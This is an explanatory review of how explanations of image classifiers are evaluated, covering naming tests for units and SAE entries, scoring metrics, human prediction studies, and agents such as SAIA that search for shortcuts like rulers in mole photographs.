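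A low error doesn't make an explanation useful. The exact explanation in the randomisation check has zero error, but it has only one attribute per class. For "chain saw", that attribute amounts to "whatever the network uses as evidence for a chain saw". Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of whether people understand the attributes.

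## What is lost when an explanation is read as a summary of the model?

An explanation that people can use is much shorter than the calculation it describes, so it has to leave something out. Readers make mistakes when they treat the explanation as a complete account of the calculation.

| What the reader sees | What the reader takes it to describe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One heatmap | How the model recognises a class | Variation between photographs |
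| The strongest example crops | Everything a direction responds to | Weaker activations |
| A short name | The direction itself | Whatever the name doesn't cover |
| A ranked list of attributes | The decision | Interactions and the unexplained remainder |

### One heatmap and one ranked list

Suppose that in 60 of 100 photographs of a bird species, the head adds 2 to the species' logit and the wing adds nothing. In the other 40, the head is hidden and the wing adds 2. A heatmap for one of the first 60 correctly highlights the head, but someone who reads it as a summary of how the network recognizes the species will expect the network to fail whenever the head is hidden.

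Averaging the contributions across photographs doesn't solve the problem. The means are 1.2 for the head and 0.8 for the wing, which suggests that the network combines the two, but it uses only one of them in each photograph. Reporting that 60 photographs follow one pattern and 40 the other would preserve this distinction.

A ranked list of attributes can mislead even if it covers most of a logit. Suppose a network computes a logit of 4 for "zebra" and 3.2 for "horse", and five listed attributes contribute 3 of the 4. The list covers 75% of the "zebra" logit, but the 1 it leaves out is larger than the 0.8 gap between the two logits. The list therefore doesn't explain why the network predicted "zebra" rather than "horse". The missing 1 may also be the sum of two large effects, such as +6 and −5. And as in the earlier example of stripes and a mane, a reader may not be able to tell from one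 number per attribute whether the network needs both attributes or only one.

### Ten striped photographs out of 1,000

Suppose an SAE entry is active on 1,000 of 20,000 photographs. The ten with the highest coefficients all show stripes, so someone names the entry "stripes". To check the name, we draw 50 at random from the 1,000 and find stripes in 15.

The estimate is 15/50, or 30%, and its standard error is

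$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{50}}\approx 0.065$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 17% to 43%. So roughly 170 to 430 of the 1,000 photographs show stripes, which is fewer than half even at the upper end.

The ten photographs with the largest coefficients all show stripes, which is very unlikely to be chance. If stripes were unrelated to the size of the coefficient, the probability of this would be about $0.3^{10}$, or 6 in a million. But these ten are only 1% of the photographs that activate the entry. If each had a coefficient of 10 and the other 990 averaged 1, the top ten would account for 100 of 1,090, or 9% of the sum of the coefficients.

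The sample justifies a description such as "strongest on stripes, but usually active without them", rather than just "stripes". The next step is to look at the 35 photographs without stripes. If they show fences, ribs and window blinds, "parallel edges" might be a better name, but we would have to test it on new photographs because we would have chosen it to fit these.

We also need to know how common stripes are in general. If 30% of all the photographs showed them, the sample would be no evidence of an overall link between stripes and the entry being active. If 2,000 of the 20,000 photographs show them, the general rate is 10%, so stripes are three times as common when the entry is active as they are overall. The entry is then active on about 300 of the striped photographs and inactive on about 1,700. The name "stripes" is too narrow because it misses about 700 of the active photographs,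 and too broad because it covers those 1,700 inactive ones. Its F1 score would be 2 × 300/(1,000 + 2,000) = 0.2.

A better sample would also show at what coefficients stripes stop appearing. We could sort the 1,000 photographs by coefficient, divide them into five groups of 200 and draw ten from each. Suppose stripes appear in 9, 4, 1, 1 and 0 of the ten, from the strongest group to the weakest. The total is again 15 of 50, but we now have some evidence that "stripes" is a reasonable name for the strongest fifth.

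### Testing a name with generated images

Many studies have tested names only on the images that produce the strongest activations. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which names single channels, had three people rate how well each name matched the channel's ten most activating images. This test would have given "stripes" a perfect rating in the example above.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, objected that such images show only the extreme end of a unit's activations. A unit here can be a channel or any other direction. Their test uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of whatever the unit's name describes, then runs the network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs. The main score is the AUC for distinguishing the generated pictures from the control photographs by the unit's activation. A second score is the difference between the two mean activations,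 divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

They first tried this on units in the output layer, where the correct name is the class. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

They then tested three naming methods on units just before the output layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the scores were 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses names by their AUC. MILAN produced names such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably, so its score may somewhat understate the quality of its names. In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers.

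The test can show that a name is wrong, but it is much less able to show that a name is incomplete. Suppose a unit responds to all pets but is named "dog". The name doesn't mention cats, so nobody generates images of them. Every generated image of a dog activates the unit and few control photographs do, so the name gets an excellent score.

### Names that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 ways of scoring a name for a unit. It illustrates the problem with six photographs, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the two dogs and the cat. The last column is the intersection divided by the union, as in Network Dissection.

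| Name | Share of active photographs that fit the name | Share of photographs fitting the name that are active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last column identifies the correct name. People who see just the strongest images can judge only the first share, which is the same for "animal" as for "pet". Generated images provide information about the second share, which doesn't distinguish "dog" from "pet".

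They turned this into two checks. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of a unit's correct labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds wrong labels until the number of labels doubles, which imitates a name that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often it did for real units in vision and language models, averaged over eight settings.

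| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most active inputs that fit the name | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100% |
| Difference in means, as in CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

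Five scores passed both checks: the three in the table (F1, intersection over union and correlation on random inputs), cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation failed when half of the inputs were the strongest ones, which is a common way to save work in studies of language models. A score that passes on random images can therefore fail when the images are chosen differently.

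Most failures occur because attributes are rare. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 10 of 1,000 photographs and 0 on the rest. With the correct name, the difference in mean activation between the photographs it covers and the others is 1. A name that covers only five of the ten still gives a difference of 0.995 (1 minus 5/995), but F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, such as those in the output layer, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct names above wrong ones. Perfect ranking would give 1 and guessing about 0. Correlation scored 0.88, the difference in means 0.70, and the share of the most active inputs that fit the name 0.67. Hidden units may be harder to name than output units. The researchers describe passing the two checks as necessary but not sufficient.

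Testing a name on all kinds of images takes a lot of human labour, since most random images hardly activate the unit. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cut the cost about 30 times with importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and corrects for this when computing the score. This makes it much easier to justify testing names beyond the top ten images.

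### Newer names for vision models

Some recent tests still cover only the strongest examples. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had a model predict each unit's activations from its description, then compared the predictions with the real activations. The scores were 0.16 for visual units, 0.24 for text units and 0.235 for units that respond to both. Descriptions based on strong examples scored higher than those based on random ones, but by only 0.02 for visual units. The test examples came from each unit's top 20, which favours descriptions of strong activations.

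*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a unit's name in a loop. A language model proposes a name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on these pictures is the name's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another name. After ten rounds, it also suggests a broader name based on the best three.

They scored the names with CoSy's AUC and with the correlation, across photographs, between a unit's activation and SigLIP's score for how well the photograph matches the name. The table shows averages over 100 units from each of six networks. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of the networks.

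| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE is ahead on both scores, but the numbers don't support the conclusion by Zaigrajew and colleagues that its names fit the full range of activations. A correlation of 0.047 means that the match with the name accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in activation. SigLIP measures the match imperfectly, so even a correct name might have a low correlation. Scoring output units by their class names in the same way would show how high the correlation can get when the name is correct.

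The search favours narrow names because it rewards the strongest response. For one unit, it moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting" and then tried the broader "table-based exercise". Zaigrajew and colleagues say the broader name captures more of what the unit has learned, but it scored lower, so the search kept "weightlifting".

They also edited photographs to remove the named object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to almost zero. This is better evidence that the named object matters in those photographs, but it doesn't show what else activates the unit. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or damaged the rest of the picture.

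LINE's AUC also fell when its search used a different image generator from the one in the CoSy test, though it remained above the other methods' AUCs. The correlation, which uses no generated pictures, stayed about the same.

### Ten maps instead of 300

A longer explanation leaves out less, but people may not be able to read it. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which draws a separate map for each channel, would produce about 8,000 maps for one photograph passed through a ResNet-34. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) reduces these to ten with a method named DCNE.

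DCNE keeps the maps of the 300 most relevant channels, writes each as one row of a matrix, and uses NMF to approximate the rows as non-negative mixtures of ten new maps. If several channels mark a bird's wing, their maps can share one of the ten. ICE and CRAFT factorise activations rather than maps.

To measure what this loses, Kondapaneni and colleagues had an annotator go through 300 photographs and outline the marks that a field guide uses to identify five similar bird species, such as a yellow belly or a white wing stripe. For each mark, they took the map that matched it best and computed the intersection over union of the two.

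The full set of 300 CRP maps had the highest average, and DCNE's ten maps came second. Kondapaneni and colleagues call the loss slight, but they show it only in a plot, without giving a number. The plot's axis ends at 0.30, so even the 300 maps matched the outlines only loosely on average.

Keeping only the ten most relevant CRP maps did much worse for every species. These maps tended to mark the same part of the bird, so a top-ten list can lose more than a summary of the same length that combines similar items.

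The measured loss also depends on how the maps divide the bird. One DCNE map covered both the orange bill and the striped crown of the white-crowned sparrow. If the bill has 100 pixels and the crown 300, a map that covers both exactly scores 100/400 = 0.25 for the bill and 0.75 for the crown, although it misses nothing. Conversely, DCNE split the waxwing's two white wing stripes between two maps, while the annotator had outlined them as one mark. For most species, the match improved as the number of maps rose to about 25 and then got worse.

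The outlines show the marks experts use, which may not be the ones the network uses. DCNE also groups its maps across photographs to describe a whole species, but only one or two groups per species matched the outlined marks well. One unmatched group for the cedar waxwing led the researchers to a field guide's remark that these birds perch at the tips of thin branches. If the network responds to the branches, it could be using a shortcut that a summary limited to the expert marks would omit. The grouping algorithm also discards outliers, so it could miss something that matters in only a few photographs.

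### Models that make the same predictions

Suppose two networks label every zebra photograph in a test set correctly, one by the stripes and the other by the mane. Their accuracy is identical, but they may label a zebra differently if its head is outside the picture. A good explanation should reveal this difference.

A test that compares explanations with one fixed answer can hide differences between models. If people outline the stripes, a map that highlights stripes gets the best score for both networks. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with simple linear models. (A Rashomon set is a group of models with similar predictions.) One model weights its two features 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them 0.5 and 0.3. If scoring compares only the order and signs of the features, the same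 explanation gets a perfect score for both models.

They propose a different score, AXE. For each case, it finds the most similar cases in the data using only the features that the explanation ranks highest. The explanation gets a high score if the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original case.

Their experiment used tables of data on credit and criminal justice, not images. The models discriminated by race or gender, but an attack had changed how they behaved on unrealistic inputs. As a result, SHAP and LIME, another method that tests altered inputs, wrongly attributed the models' decisions to a harmless feature. The researchers then wrote correct and false explanations by hand and checked which ones each score ranked higher.

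AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten comparisons. In one credit model, for example, the explanation that named the protected feature scored 1.00 and the one that named the harmless feature scored 0.68. A score based on altering the supposedly important features and measuring the change in output was wrong in three comparisons, and one based on altering the supposedly unimportant features was wrong in seven.

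This is good evidence that AXE resists this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't solve the zebra problem. AXE uses only the data, the predictions and the explanation, so if two models make the same prediction for every case, any given explanation gets the same score for both, however differently they work. Rawal and colleagues claim only that AXE can distinguish models whose predictions differ. To tell the two zebra networks apart, we need photographs in which stripes and mane don't occur together, which we could make, for example, by editing out the mane.

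### What a summary should state

A few additional facts would prevent many of these mistakes. For the stripes example, with some further invented results, they might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Images used | 20,000 photographs from the validation set; the entry is active on 1,000 |
| Range sampled | All ten of the strongest show stripes, and so do 15 of 50 drawn at random from the 1,000 (95% interval 17–43%) |
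| Share of the output covered | Five listed attributes contribute 3 of a "zebra" logit of 4 |
| Stability across runs | A similar entry, with a similar effect when removed, in three of five SAEs trained with other seeds |

The first row should also include how the researchers selected the images. A sample of correctly classified zebras can't show what the entry does when the network makes a mistake, and researchers shouldn't test a name on the same images they used to choose it.

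The share of the output needs the most care. Positive and negative contributions should appear separately, since +6 and −5, for example, add up to only 1. If the question is why the model chose one class over another, the share should refer to the difference between the two classes' logits. When contributions don't add up to the output, the summary can report SURF's errors instead, at least for the final layer.

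The result may change with the sample of images, the layer or the explanation method, as well as with the seed. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, four methods explained the same diabetes prediction by the same network. In the SHAP explanation, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, while in the LIME and Integrated Gradients explanations it counted in favour. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt the direction it gave for body mass index.

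## Do these explanations help people predict a model and find its errors?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from heatmaps if the networks in the caption experiment relied on the object or on the word written in the picture.

The experiment used two of the networks and 50 people recruited online. One network had trained on captions that always named the object, and the other on captions that were always random words. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each pairing of three classes with two heatmap methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, people saw four photographs with their heatmaps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, each on a 10-point scale, and how confident they were.

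The ratings identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were very confident in roughly the same share of their wrong answers as their right ones. Changing the heatmap method didn't solve the problem, because whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

The network trained on random captions is the clearest case, since its captions carried no information about the class. Even so, people who saw its heatmaps for cabs found no clear difference in importance between the cab and the caption. This may be because a cab is much larger than a caption. Suppose a heatmap assigns 0.8 to each of a caption's 1,000 pixels and 0.1 to each of a cab's 20,000 pixels. The caption looks brighter, but its values add up to 800, while the cab's add up to 2,000.

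These people saw only heatmaps, so the study doesn't show whether TCAV scores would have helped them.

### Predicting the model's output

Someone who has learned the rule a model follows should be able to predict its output on new images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) based a test with 1,150 participants on this idea.

Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then guessed the model's predictions for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, studying 15 images and making 21 guesses in total. Heatmaps shown during the guesses could have given the answers away without teaching participants the model's rule.

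The score compares people who studied explanations with people who studied the same images without them:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanations}}{\text{accuracy without explanations}}$$

Accuracy here means agreement with the model, even when the model is wrong. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

Another group saw maps of eye-catching regions, which a program computed without using the model. This controls for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention. Each group had about 30 people, and nobody was in more than one.

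Colin and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by the leaf's shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes and red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the network had misclassified half of the images, so a person who simply recognised the animals would agree with it only half the time.

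Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on CRAFT and ACE. The table shows the scores.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of eye-catching regions | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, attributes without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, attributes with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The best heatmap method was Grad-CAM for the huskies, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad for the leaves, and the plain gradient for the foxes. The plain gradient scored only 1.06 for the huskies, so the best method for one task can be nearly useless for another.

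In the test with huskies and wolves, people correctly predicted the network's output 62% of the time without explanations, 82% with Grad-CAM and 94% with CRAFT, averaged over three sessions. A version of CRAFT that showed a class's attributes but not where they were in the photograph did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so most of CRAFT's lead came from showing people both the attributes and their locations.

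For the leaves, participants scored 86% with CRAFT and 85% with the best heatmaps. Chance could easily produce a difference this small if CRAFT's groups were about as large as those in the original study. The scores for the heatmaps and for no explanation are identical to those that Colin and colleagues had published, so CRAFT's participants probably took part at a different time from the people they were compared with. This is another reason not to rely on small differences.

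### Why the foxes were harder

No explanation helped people predict how the network would classify the foxes. People were right 52% of the time with CRAFT, which is close to chance, and 60% of the time without explanations. This rules out a benefit as large as the one CRAFT had in the first task, but it doesn't prove that CRAFT confused people, since the heatmap scores for this task ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 and the differences between those groups were not significant.

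Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure of the heatmaps. The first was that the maps for the foxes were less faithful, but deletion scores didn't show this. Across the other two tasks, methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. The second was that the maps were too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how well a standard image format could compress the maps, and it didn't explain the failure either.

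The third reason had more support. The heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, as measured by a score that approximates human judgments of similarity. For the foxes, the similarity was high with every method, and a map that highlights the ears of both species doesn't show how they differ.

Colin and colleagues concluded that people may need to know what the network responds to as well as where. CRAFT is designed to show both, so its failure on the foxes weakens their argument. The attributes may have had the same problem as the heatmaps, because a row of crops showing kit fox ears can look much like a row showing red fox ears. Or 15 examples may be too few to learn a complicated rule. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could describe the difference between the two rows in words, or give people many more examples.

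Later tests of discovered attributes have often used easier tasks. In the HU-MCD study, people only matched and described attributes. In Gu and colleagues' 2026 test, a vision-language model made the predictions instead of a person, and they were about SAE entries, not classes. Good results on either test don't show that a person could predict the classifier.

### Accepting wrong predictions

People may also use an explanation to decide whether to trust a prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this with 950 participants and four explanation methods. They mostly used photographs of bird species that few participants would know, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

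Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet computes the evidence for each class separately in small regions and adds it up, so its heatmaps show all the evidence that determines the prediction. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare regions of the image with prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs. A prototype is like a discovered attribute that people see only as an example crop. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities for each class, while ProtoTree uses them to choose a path through a decision tree.

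In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct class. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second. The table shows the results for birds.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
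| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, since people tended to find an explanation convincing even when the prediction was wrong. But the study had no group without explanations, because a photograph with neither an explanation nor a species name would have given people nothing to judge. Some participants may have accepted predictions because they expected the model to be right. The explanations didn't prevent this misplaced trust, but we can't tell from the results how much of it they caused.

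The last two rows show that people using Grad-CAM chose the correct class 71% of the time when the model was right but only 26% when it was wrong, about the rate expected from guessing. The explanations were therefore less useful when the model was wrong, which is when a user needs to overrule it.

Participants also had trouble reading an explanation that was complete. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the largest total, so anyone who could add up the colours would know the model's prediction. Participants identified it only 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the four classes looked too similar for people to compare their totals by eye.

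For the prototype methods, the difficulty was judging similarity. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of the same pairs of patches. Any method that explains an attribute with example crops could have this problem, because a network's similarity score for two crops can differ from a person's judgment of whether they match.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these tests for relying on people's ratings of vague qualities, which vary widely. It also objects that the tests hid the similarity values and showed the prototypes class by class, which is not how many such models reach a decision. The objection is fair, but people in a pilot study were overwhelmed by the full explanations of ProtoTree, which had 511 decision nodes. Kim, Meister and colleagues therefore showed participants a much simpler version.

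Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without them only if its accuracy was 6.2% higher for low-risk uses and 10.9% higher for high-risk uses. This preference is poor evidence that explanations help, and it could lead a hospital to choose a less accurate model for explanations that don't help it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The network that classified huskies and wolves relied on the background as a shortcut, and many participants worked this out from the explanations. But the background is large, appears in every photograph and affected most of the predictions. A small or rare shortcut is much harder to find.

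Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. A user who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's logo can compare heatmaps for scans with and without it, but a user without that suspicion may dismiss a few bright pixels in a corner as noise. Colin and colleagues describe a study that used generated images so that the researchers knew which features biased the model. People identified these features no better with attribute-based explanations than with no explanation.

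Looking at more heatmaps helps only if the unusual ones stand out, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heatmaps of many images from one class. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 photographs as "boat", and the heatmap highlights the hull in 950 of them and a photographer's name at bottom left in the other 50. Someone who looks at ten random heatmaps has a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50, and an average of all 1,000 would barely show them. Clustering can put the 50 heatmaps in their own group, so a person needs to look at only a few examples from each group.

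The method groups maps by where they are bright, so it works best for shortcuts that stay in one place. If the photographer's name could appear anywhere in the picture, the heatmaps that highlight it might not form a group. A cluster shows only that the network treats some photographs differently, so a person still has to decide whether the reason is a shortcut or something harmless, such as boats that face the other way. Clustering also can't correct an unfaithful heatmap.

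### An agent that tests its own guesses

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated more of this work in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, is a language model that can run experiments on a classifier. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so a current model might do better.

The agent writes short programs that retrieve the photographs that score highest for a class, generate new pictures from text, edit existing pictures and run the classifier on the results. It proposes attributes that might explain the scores, tests them and settles on a description, such as "teddy bears in educational settings".

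A second stage checks this description. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should get high scores and ten for pictures that should get low ones. In the teddy bear example, all 20 pictures show a teddy bear, but only the first ten have an educational setting. If the average scores of the two groups differ by enough, the agent stops. Otherwise, it examines the pictures that didn't fit and starts again. The highest-scoring teddy bear pictures showed a child playing with the bear, so the agent revised its explanation. Most runs took two to four rounds. The maximum is ten, which costs about three dollars.

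MAIA, an earlier agent, works similarly but lacks the second stage. In the article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MIT CSAIL, where researchers developed MAIA, contrasts the agent with methods that label a model's components in a single step.

### Models with planted shortcuts

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues combined existing networks into 130 models, each with a known shortcut. In each model, Grounding DINO scores an object, such as a bird, and a second network checks for a planted attribute, such as a beach in the background. The model reduces the score if the attribute is missing. The planted attributes include colours, materials, backgrounds and a person's age or gender. Li and colleagues tested a strong and a weak version of each shortcut.

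A description's predictiveness is the share of 20 generated pictures for which it correctly predicts whether the model's score will be high or low. A description that is right for 17 of them has a predictiveness of 0.85. The average predictiveness of SAIA's descriptions rose over successive rounds and came close to that of the correct descriptions. It was also higher than that of three alternatives, including one that ran ten agents without the second stage and kept the best description.

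This measure somewhat favours SAIA, because SAIA's second stage uses nearly the same test to decide when to stop. In a more independent check, GPT-4 compared pairs of descriptions with the correct one. For strong shortcuts, it chose SAIA's description over each alternative's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference.

Ten other models each had two planted attributes. In five of them, the model gave a high score only when both were present, such as for a bench that was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes for four of these models. In the other five, either attribute was enough for a high score, and SAIA found both for only one. MAIA didn't find both for any of the ten.

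SAIA found neither attribute for three of the five models. Li and colleagues suggest that when either attribute is enough, SAIA stops too early because it has already found one, but this can't explain those three models. For the model that responds to benches that are wooden or on a beach, SAIA reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, so this description is related to a planted attribute, but it would mislead someone who wanted to fix the model.

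The benchmark is also easier than a search for an unknown shortcut. SAIA was instructed to look for biases, and its instructions listed kinds such as settings and demographic groups, with a preference for white dogs as an example. Every one of the 130 models had a shortcut, so the results don't show how often SAIA would report one in a model that has none. Most of the models used a text description to detect the planted attribute, and the shortcut was always something a short phrase could express.

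SAIA also did worse when the planted attribute went against a stereotype, as with a detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. The language model may be less likely to propose such an attribute, and the image generator may be less likely to draw it. When Li and colleagues asked the image generator for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man.

### From planted shortcuts to real models

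Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to CLIP and to YOLOv8, an object detector for self-driving cars. They checked SAIA's conclusions on real photographs, selected by whether they contained the reported attribute. The table shows the average scores. CLIP's scores measure the similarity between a picture and a text, so they aren't comparable with YOLOv8's.

| Model and object | Reported attribute | Attribute present | Attribute absent |
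|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The result for pedestrians would be alarming if the crossing itself caused the difference, because a self-driving car also has to detect people who cross elsewhere. But photographs with and without a crossing can differ in other ways. People on a crossing may be closer to the camera, for instance, or less likely to stand behind a parked car. A better test would be to remove the crossing from a photograph and leave the pedestrian unchanged.

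The result for teachers shows a different difficulty, because a classroom background is reasonable evidence that someone is a teacher. Little else in a photograph distinguishes a teacher from any other adult. SAIA looks for attributes that affect the score. Li and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't determine whether the model should use them, so a person has to decide.

### Named or discovered attributes for an unknown shortcut

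Suppose a ruler appears in 2% of a network's training photographs of malignant moles, and the network has learned that a ruler indicates cancer. A doctor who suspects this can define "ruler" as a named attribute and compute its TCAV score, or add a ruler to photographs of harmless moles and see whether the logit for cancer rises. The second test is easy to run and gives a clear answer. If nobody suspects the ruler, it won't be on the list of named attributes, and the other attributes' scores may all look reasonable.

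An algorithm can find the ruler without anyone suspecting it, but only if its photographs include enough rulers. ACE used 50 photographs per class. With a rate of 2%, the probability that none of them shows a ruler is

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

and the probability that at most two do is about 0.92. Since ACE discards groups of segments that come from only a few photographs, it would probably drop the ruler even when its sample included one.

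With 5,000 photographs, about 100 would show a ruler, which gives a factorisation or an SAE a much better chance of finding it. The ruler could still go unnoticed in a list sorted by average importance. If it adds 5 to the logit whenever it appears, its average contribution across all 5,000 is only 0.1, so it ranks below an attribute that adds 0.2 in every photograph. To find rare shortcuts, we should also sort the attributes by their average effect in the photographs where they appear.

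An agent such as SAIA combines some advantages of both approaches. It begins with the highest-scoring photographs, many of which will contain a ruler if rulers raise the score a lot. It can then treat "ruler" as a named attribute and test it on new pictures. But SAIA takes its photographs from ImageNet, which is a poor source of moles with rulers, so a hospital would have to supply its own. A language model must also be able to describe the attribute, and an image generator must be able to draw it. They can do this for a ruler, but may not be able to for a faint noise pattern from one hospital's camera. In that case, clustering the network's activations and checking whether a cluster comes mostly from one hospital is more likely to expose the shortcut, even if nobody can see the pattern in the photographs.
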